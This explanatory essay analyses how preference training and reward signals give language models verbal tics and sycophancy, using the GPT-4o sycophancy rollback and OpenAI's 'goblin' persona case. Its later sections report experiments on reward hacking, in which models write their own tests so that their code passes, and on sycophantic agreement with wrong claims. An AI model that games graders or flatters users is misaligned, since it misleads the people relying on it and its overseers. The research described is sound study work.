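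Raters may like these words because they are used to them. Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* in 2024 that words like "delve" may be more common in the English that raters speak, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no variety in which they were especially common. But this test is weak because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appears about once per million words in Wikipedia, so even a threefold regional difference would amount to about two extra uses. Age could also explain the preference, since raters tend to be young and almost all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

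### Imitation or preference?

Llama Instruct differs from Llama Base in having had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that nothing in Instruct's training besides preference training is known to cause overuse, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages. If the example answers used for fine-tuning already contained "underscore", the model would have used the word more even without preference training.

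Some developers release a copy of their model after each training stage, which makes it possible to compare the stages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares such copies using PASTA, a method that weakens the part of a model's style that makes its text sound machine-written. If an AI-text detector's readings drop a lot afterwards, the removable style was strong. In Tülu, a model family built on Llama, the copies taken after SFT showed drops of 51 points for college essays and 59 for scientific abstracts. SFT generally left the strongest and most stable signature, and later stages added to it in some genres. In the OLMo family, for example, the drop for scientific abstracts was 9.4 points after SFT and 22 after DPO. Preference training may therefore matter more in scientific abstracts, the genre Juzek and Ward studied, than elsewhere,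 although a detector's reading is a much broader measure than the frequency of a word.

Preference training doesn't always produce a given tic. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" in 12 open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including base, SFT and DPO versions. Ten used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and the highest rate was 1.41. The rate was 0.94 for people and between 2.38 and 8.68 for models available through commercial interfaces. The open models evidently lacked whatever made the construction so common in the commercial ones, which could be a particular set of comparisons or example answers, or something related to model size. Only two of the 12 were trained with DPO, so this is weak evidence about preference training in general.

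### What reward models learn

A phrase can earn a higher score even if raters don't care about it. If good answers happen to contain more technical language, a reward model that scores technical language highly will predict the raters' choices fairly well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts involving length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both answers in a pair had been through a similar edit. They then compared the scores of four open reward models with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

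For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. Across all five features, the amount of a feature had a slight negative correlation with human preference (−0.12 on average) but a positive correlation with reward model preference (+0.36).

The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four reward models, when only one answer had jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. In the controlled pairs, where jargon was nearly the only difference, people liked it less than the training data would suggest, probably because jargon in the training data often appeared alongside qualities that raters wanted. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the jargon-heavy answer lost, the reward models' disagreement with people on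 jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the bias depends on which comparisons a reward model learns from.

The sycophancy test included a well-known tic, pairing a plain answer about the benefits of exercise with a version that opened "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the flattering version in such pairs about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to judge the pairs, the models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

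Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so an effusive opener could spread because of these judges even if people are indifferent to it. However, the rewritten answers were cruder than most real flattery, and newer judges may behave differently.

The instructions given to a judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had Claude Opus write scoring guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the guideline for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". They then trained copies of a small Llama model with a judge that followed either the guideline for a value or one for its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained toward the values agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of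 test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points. However, the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

### How a small preference grows

The remaining premise is mathematical. It rests on the formula from the first section for ideal training with a KL penalty:

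new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

The formula holds because, at the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the average reward minus the penalty. So r − β ln(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer.

Now compare answer A, which contains a certain feature, with answer B, which is otherwise the same. If raters choose A with probability p, an accurate reward model scores it ln(p/(1 − p)) higher. Substituting this into the formula gives

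new odds of A over B = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

In other words, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The 52.4% from Juzek and Ward's experiment corresponds to raters' odds of about 1.10 to 1 and a reward gap of 0.096. If 1% of the starting model's answers have the feature, the share after training depends heavily on β.

| β | The odds rise by a factor of | Share of answers with the feature |
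|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% |

As before, the figures are only an illustration. Developers rarely reveal β or the scale of their rewards, and the 52.4% describes a group of words, so the preference for any one of them was presumably smaller. The formula also magnifies the uncertainty about the raters' preference along with the preference itself. With β at 0.05, the ends of the 49% to 56% interval correspond to anything from a 43% fall in the odds to an 83-fold rise. We therefore can't conclude from the formula that this preference produced a tic.

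Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a behavior more common. (They define β as the strength of optimization, which is the inverse of its meaning here.) For a behavior that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is

q(1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here q is the behavior's share of the starting model's answers, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. If q is zero, the change is zero, so optimization cannot spread a phrase that the starting model never uses. Because e^(r/β) grows steeply when β is small, a few answers with very high scores can determine whether a phrase spreads. A phrase that appears in some of the highest-scoring answers could therefore spread even if it slightly lowers the score of most answers that contain it.

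Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with open reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections did on the rest. They then used best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where reward models favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

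The formula also applies to DPO, which has the same ideal solution under mild assumptions. But Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found that DPO learns some behaviors faster than others. They trained Llama 2 to respond "Yes" or "No" to statements that fit or contradicted a given personality or belief. Training went fastest when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement started far apart. Im and Li did not test whether this carries over to writing style. If it does, a conspicuous feature such as a fixed opener might become more common before the model learns subtler differences in quality.

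Some current training has no KL penalty. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement-learning stage of the open model Olmo 3 omits it and uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, so the formula doesn't describe that stage. Raters' tastes could still enter earlier, because the Instruct version first goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs, and a GPT model judged some of them.

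### Do raters reward agreement?

With effusive openers such as "You're absolutely right", unlike with "underscore", raters might be rewarding the agreement and not the wording. In the classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people had chosen. No single feature shifted the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but so was truthfulness in some analyses, and the ranking varied with the method.

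They also examined the Claude 2 reward model. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This partly reflects the quality of the writing, since the researchers had selected the agreeing answers from thousands of candidates for their high scores. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

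During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes, which are both forms of sycophancy. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition of mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed to it.

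Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the question with a better measure, which also records whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer and how often it was less agreeable. The last two columns give the difference between these two shares for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
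|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the HH-RLHF dataset, which Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since people favored answers that confirmed something true. This weakens the idea that raters simply enjoy flattery. But a reward model trained on mostly deserved agreement may still learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward it when the user is wrong.

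The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored agreement on invalid moral claims. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues predict that this setup rewards sycophancy more, because people with a mistaken belief will favor answers that share it. The Arena result fits their conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

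### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when developers change the mixture of rewards. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025. By April 27, the company had concluded that the model's behavior was wrong and had changed its system prompt as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

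Adding a new signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on thumbs ratings. With only the primary signal, training suppresses flattery. If thumbs ratings get 40% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02, and training starts to favor flattery slightly. As the formula above shows, even a slight advantage can grow.

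OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had gone into the new reward, so the trial was a poor safeguard. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

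The episode is strong evidence that a change in rewards can alter how a model treats hundreds of millions of people within days, but it is weaker evidence about verbal tics. OpenAI's account gives no phrase counts and no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed or whether it made any stock phrase more common. OpenAI did trace the habit of using the word "goblin" to a particular reward.

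## The goblin case: how a reward for one persona spread a word

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a persona called "Nerdy", one of several settings that changed the tone of the chatbot's answers. The persona's system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the persona. In its April 2026 investigation, the company concluded that this reward had favored metaphors about goblins and other creatures, and that the habit had then spread to answers for people who had never chosen the persona.

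### How OpenAI found the reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started counting particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It has not published the underlying rates, so "goblin" may still have been rare. An increase from 4 to 11 uses per 100,000 answers, for example, would also be 175%.

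The complaints became more specific after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. In the forum thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user describes getting the word "goblin" three times in four messages. The examples include "legal goblins" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins", so the model apparently used the word as a metaphor for any small hidden nuisance.

OpenAI then broke down ChatGPT's answers by persona. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as under the other settings. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly across personas.

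A chart by OpenAI, whose figures the magazine PC Gamer reported, compares GPT-5.4 with the earlier GPT-5.2.

| Persona | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Decrease |

The rise under the Nerdy persona is about 40-fold. A playful system prompt encourages odd metaphors even in a model without special training, but if the prompt stayed the same, it cannot explain such a large difference between two models.

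By a rough estimate, Nerdy supplied only about 8% of goblin mentions under GPT-5.2, so the concentration in that persona seems to have been recent. The estimate assumes that the mix of personas stayed the same and that goblin mentions rose about as much across the other personas as they did in Default. So the increase OpenAI noticed after GPT-5.1 may have had little to do with people choosing Nerdy.

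To look for a cause in training, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare rollouts for the same task that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with those that did not. The reward signal designed for the Nerdy persona stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favoring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to favor creatures or not, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance.

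Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks both prompt mentions of goblins and attract high scores. It does not isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin in it may be livelier throughout, and the liveliness may have raised its score. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of reward models by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "problem" and scored the answers again, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters less for explaining how the word spread, because training also reinforces a word that merely accompanies the quality the reward was meant to encourage.

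OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human ratings, a judge model or something else. The case is therefore evidence that a reward can make a model use a word habitually, but not that human raters preferred answers that mentioned goblins.

### The rise outside the persona

None of this explained why goblins also appeared in responses to people who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

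Some arithmetic shows why proportional growth is informative. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding an amount δ to a token's score multiplies its odds like this:

new odds = old odds × e^δ

For a rare word, the odds and the probability are almost the same, so if training raises the score of "goblin" by the same δ in every context, the word becomes more common by about the same factor in every context. With invented figures, a δ of 1.1 would raise the rate from 1% to about 3% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to about 0.03% without it. One would expect this parallel rise if training had made the word more likely in general without teaching the model to use it only with the Nerdy prompt.

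The parallel rise in the training samples is hard to reconcile with the chart of the personas, where goblins became 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The samples came from different stages of training, whereas the chart compares two released models answering whatever their users asked, so other parts of training or changes in use could have kept the increase under Default small. The parallel rise is good evidence that something was spreading, but it doesn't show how much of the habit reached ordinary users.

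After OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The drop shows how much the persona's prompt had contributed to the total, but the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 launched without the persona and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

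OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which led it to suspect a feedback loop through reused rollouts. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also instructed Codex not to mention goblins.

### Measured and inferred

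OpenAI presents its findings as one story, but the steps have different kinds of support.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Goblin mentions rose after GPT-5.1 and again with GPT-5.4 | Counts of ChatGPT responses |
| Nerdy responses contained most of them | Counts of ChatGPT responses |
| The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to creature answers | Comparison of training answers, showing a correlation |
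| The reward made the words more common under Nerdy | Inference from that correlation and the rise in mentions |
| The habit transferred from Nerdy to other contexts | Inference from the parallel rise during training |
| Reused rollouts strengthened the habit | Inference from finding the words in the SFT data |

The word could have spread in two ways. The reward may have changed the model's behavior directly in all contexts, since the same weights produce Nerdy and ordinary answers. Or the model may have learned the word for ordinary use from the SFT examples. OpenAI could have tested these explanations by training four versions of a model, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without creature words in the SFT data. It reports no such experiment, and its remedy changed the reward and the data together, so even if a later model doesn't use the word, that wouldn't show how it spread.

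The parallel rise suggests that direct transfer caused at least part of the spread. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the SFT examples contained the words or how many one would expect in ordinary text. GPT-5.5 doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because its training apparently included both the reward and the unfiltered data.

Something else in training might also have made the words more common, with or without the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and there is some evidence that it did. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the linguistics blogger Ace Linguist searched an archive of personal chats and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from November 23, 2024. "Goblin" first appeared on March 27, 2025. Ace Linguist suspects that Tumblr, where people call themselves things like "art goblin",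 influenced the model, and notes that OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from Tumblr and Reddit. Ace Linguist acknowledges that this is speculation, and one person's chats can't show how common the words were overall.

The early uses of "goblin" are consistent with OpenAI's account. Shapira and colleagues showed that optimization cannot spread a behavior that the starting model never produces, so the Nerdy reward could have spread the word only if the model already used it sometimes. The model could have picked it up from social media text. But if the default persona was already using the word in casual conversation, some of the later increase outside the Nerdy persona may have had nothing to do with Nerdy.

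### Ten samples at a time

The Codex instruction became public in late April 2026, shortly before OpenAI explained it, and people began looking for "goblin" in the models' output. LM Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, described the phenomenon as real and published a chart of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" on its site, where no instruction forbade those words.

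A blogger who tested the models directly found much less. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of experiments in which each of five GPT models answered each prompt ten times. One prompt asked for a creature starting with "G", another for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and a third asked what the model would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The table shows how many of the ten answers mentioned a goblin when there was no system prompt.

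| Model | Creature starting with "G" | Favorite "g…n" word | Fantasy conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, there were 18 goblins in 150 answers, and 13 of those goblins came from GPT-5.2. With the Codex system prompt, which forbids irrelevant mentions of goblins, there were four in another 150 answers. When asked in a fourth prompt whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" all ten times without the Codex prompt and "Good" all ten times with it.

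The blogger took the results as evidence against the idea that goblins came from RLHF, since a habit with that origin should have shown up in these tests. The blogger leaned toward the view that coding personas sometimes triggered the habit. After OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger added a line conceding that Scott Alexander, another blogger, had been right. Alexander had guessed that a couple of human raters loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. OpenAI's account supports the part about exaggeration but doesn't mention any raters.

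The tests could have missed the habit for several reasons, including their small size. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten answers will contain no goblins about 90% of the time. Even if the rate were 25%, a sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time. A tester needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% habit at least once.

The prompts were also a poor test of the habit. Users were complaining about metaphors in explanations, and a one-word answer can't contain one. A model might choose "goblin" from the creatures that start with "G" but never call a contract's exclusions little goblins, or the reverse. GPT-5.2 used "goblin" the most in these tests, although OpenAI's counts show that GPT-5.4 used it more in practice.

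Single questions also don't show how using a word once in a conversation tends to make it more likely to come up again. One person who replied to the post described giving GPT-5.5 instructions that included having a wry sense of humor. After this user told the model they liked its goblins, the word came up in every other turn. Another reader tried for a few minutes to elicit the word and couldn't.

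Tone may also affect how often creatures appear. Ace Linguist had seen them in casual chats but never saw a goblin in Codex, and suspected that habitually addressing Codex in an authoritative voice was the reason. In OpenAI's chart, mentions rose most under the playful personas and fell under Efficient and Professional, which fits this explanation. A better test would have used several hundred casual, multi-turn conversations, with and without a playful system prompt.

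Even a careful tester needs to know what to look for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a short essay on OpenAI's findings, argues that people noticed this case only because the side effect was a single noun that anyone could search for. It suggests that similar leaks probably affect things like formatting, confidence and the use of software tools, where they would be harder to spot. The essay offers no data on how common such leaks are, but the first count of goblins did depend on one researcher asking to include the word, and OpenAI notes that no standard evaluation had pointed to the problem.

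### Which habits stay with their prompt

Rewarding a model under one prompt sometimes changes its answers under other prompts, but not always. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the goblins as an example of such spread and proposes a theory of when it happens. It suggests that a model's default persona still influences its answers when a system prompt asks for another character. In this theory, if the prompt used in training brings out something close to the default persona, training changes that persona, and the new behavior appears whatever the prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out a very different character mostly changes that character, and the behavior stays with it.

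They tested the idea on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of four behaviors and 15 system prompts, 120 copies in all. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", instructions to be an angel or an amnesiac, and a string of gibberish.

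For the goblin experiment, Zhao and colleagues sampled 10,000 user messages from a public training set and had Qwen3-4B answer them under a nerdy, playful prompt that required the word "goblin". Asked for the time in Perth, the model brought up "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They kept only answers containing the word and trained each copy to imitate them under its assigned system prompt. This doesn't reproduce what OpenAI did, because it is supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contain the word. OpenAI's models wrote their own answers, presumably most without goblins, and a reward made some of those answers more likely.

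To measure how far a behavior spread, the researchers calculated its narrowness:

Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

In one set of goblin models, 63.8% of answers mentioned goblins under the training prompt and 0.4% did under other prompts, so Δ was about 63 points. A Δ near zero means the behavior is about equally common under both kinds of prompt. This is also the result when the model never learned the behavior, so Δ is informative only alongside the rate under the training prompt.

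They also needed a number for how far each prompt's persona was from the default. Before any fine-tuning, they gave the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, recorded its internal activity at the last token of each text, and averaged the results into one vector per prompt. The distance from the default persona is

d = 1 − cos(angle between the prompt's vector and the default vector)

averaged over the model's middle layers. It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

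Training under more distant prompts did produce narrower behavior. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. When Zhao and colleagues compared only the rank order of the prompts, the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may have raised the first figures. They recommend using distance to compare prompts, and warn against using it to estimate how far a particular behavior will spread.

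Activation patching gave some idea of where in the input the difference arises. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model but replaced part of its internal activity at one layer with the original model's activity on the same input. If the model then mentioned goblins less often, the habit had depended on the replaced activity. In models with a narrow goblin habit, replacing the activity at the system prompt had a large effect, while replacing it at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's answer had little. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins everywhere, the reverse was true. This makes sense because every conversation contains the same answer marker, whatever the system prompt.

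### Training in two stages

Correlations can't establish that closeness to the default persona causes a behavior to spread, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under another prompt. Average narrowness was 63.5 points without the first stage and 4.8 with it.

The first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins nearly everywhere, so the change in how the second stage spread is less dramatic than it sounds.

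| Training | Goblins under the second-stage prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage raised the rate under other prompts by 21.6 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%. In a model that had skipped the first stage, the same training left that rate at 0.4%. So the first stage made the effect of the second spread more, but the fall in narrowness exaggerates how much.

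Experiments in which the first stage contained no goblins are more convincing, but their results are weaker for goblins. Zhao and colleagues took a prompt they call "Playful mentor" and trained the model to answer ordinary web text under it as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the persona's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the target behaviors under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Goblin use stayed mostly confined to the persona, even though the persona had become almost identical to the default by the distance measure.

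The starting figures also vary widely by behavior, even with the same prompt. This may be partly because the measure doesn't subtract how often the original model behaved that way. If a model already tended to confirm wrong answers, its sycophancy will seem to have spread. This matters less for goblins, which models rarely mention in answer to unrelated questions without such training.

### Nerdy should have stayed narrow

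The "playful mentor" prompt is the first sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt, so it is the closest thing to a direct test. When the small model learned a goblin habit under that sentence, the habit barely spread. From that result alone, one would expect the goblins in ChatGPT to stay with the Nerdy persona, but OpenAI found that they spread beyond it.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring spread in two ways. Suppose that 8% of Nerdy answers mentioned a goblin. With the 78-fold difference calculated earlier, about 0.1% of other answers would, and Δ would be 7.9 points out of a possible 8. By the standard of Zhao and colleagues, the habit in GPT-5.4 was extremely narrow. OpenAI was looking at proportional growth, and a rate can multiply many times while staying far below 1%. The 0.4% that the small models reached under other prompts may be a large multiple of their starting rate. In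 a service with hundreds of millions of users, a rate of that size would still put goblins in a great many answers.

This doesn't account for GPT-5.5, which had no Nerdy persona but used the words more than its predecessor. OpenAI's feedback loop would fit the theory if the company reused Nerdy rollouts as SFT examples without the Nerdy prompt. The model would then have learned to mention goblins in its default persona, and the theory predicts that a habit learned there will spread widely. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt with the examples.

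The two-stage results suggest another possible explanation. ChatGPT's default persona may already have mentioned goblins now and then, as the chats from 2024 and 2025 suggest, which would have made a later reward under Nerdy more likely to strengthen the habit everywhere. Reinforcement learning may also spread habits differently from imitation, and OpenAI's models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. The theory can explain what OpenAI saw, but only by assuming details that OpenAI hasn't published.

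The theory may also not cover the way people encountered the goblins. Zhao and colleagues define a context as a fixed system prompt, and they leave open whether their findings extend to contexts that a user creates through tone or over several turns. If casual conversation brings the creatures out, it may be such a context.

### Keeping the default persona in place

Zhao and colleagues used their theory to design a way of stopping a behavior from spreading, which they call persona-preserving regularization. An ordinary KL penalty applies under the prompt used in training, so it also makes the intended behavior harder to learn. Their version applies under the default prompt instead:

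loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL divergence from the original model under the default prompt

The model can then change freely under the training prompt as long as its default answers stay much the same. A simpler variant mixes the training examples with answers the original model wrote under the default prompt.

They tried both on goblins, using "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt because habits learned under it spread easily. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned goblins.

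| Model | Method | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed-in answers | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed-in answers | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but goblins also became much rarer under a range of prompts not used in training. This supports the idea that the default persona carries a behavior from one context to another. It also suggests a way to train a playful persona without changing the rest of the model, though a few percent of answers still mentioned goblins where they weren't wanted.

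Zhao and colleagues also tested the method in reinforcement learning, but on reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grading flaw that let the model pass by writing its own meaningless test. After ordinary training, the model exploited the flaw in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt. With the new penalty, it did so in at most 0.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the cheating, but accuracy improved less. Under the training prompt, it rose from 38.0% to 40.7% with the ordinary penalty and to 44.2% with the new one, although results varied by several points between runs.

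In that experiment, the cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, which left the reward little to strengthen. If the same thing happened with a playful persona, the penalty might remove goblins from Nerdy's answers as well as from all the others. But goblins were already turning up in ordinary answers, so the reward would have had more to strengthen.

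### Related experiments

A later paper, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), used supervised fine-tuning to give models various personas, then measured how often each persona appeared on inputs like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. The two rates often fell along a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches out differences between rates close to 0% or 100%. Similarly, OpenAI found that goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt rose together. In both cases, the rate in one setting helps predict the rate in the other.

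For a persona that gave unsafe answers, the line was steeper when *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* trained only earlier layers than when it trained only later ones. How far a habit spreads may therefore depend on how developers train the model as well as on the prompt they use.

In another case, the effects of reinforcement learning spread less widely. *RL creates split personas* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model became strongly reward-seeking, but it did not develop the generally harmful behavior that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Neither study tested OpenAI's account, which would require rewarding a word under one persona and then counting it under others.

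## Mode collapse: can lost variety explain tics?

OpenAI's account of the goblins depends on a reward that favored one word. Mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's output, could produce a tic without such a reward. The name comes from the mode of a distribution, which is its most likely value. If a phrase is already the most common way to open an answer, a model that loses variety may open nearly every answer with it.

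One way to put a number on variety is the effective number of options:

N = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each option and H is the Shannon entropy. A model that uses ten openings equally often has an N of 10. If it uses one of them 91% of the time and the other nine 1% of the time each, N is about 1.6. Mode collapse is a fall in N from one stage of training to a later one, measured with the same prompt and sampling settings.

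Researchers usually look for mode collapse by giving a model the same prompt many times, whereas a tic recurs across different prompts. A model could answer each question the same way every time without repeating any phrase across questions, or it could vary its answers widely and still put "it's worth noting" in all of them. So mode collapse can explain a tic only if the same phrase is the most likely choice in many contexts.

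### Sharpening, bias and convergence

Suppose a model can begin an answer with opening A, B or C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales them to sum to 100%, as a low sampling temperature does. Bias makes one particular option more likely. The table shows the result if training raises all three probabilities to the fourth power, or instead multiplies the odds of C by five.

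| Opening | Before | After sharpening | After bias toward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57.5% | 20% |
| B | 35% | 33.7% | 17.5% |
| C | 25% | 8.8% | 62.5% |
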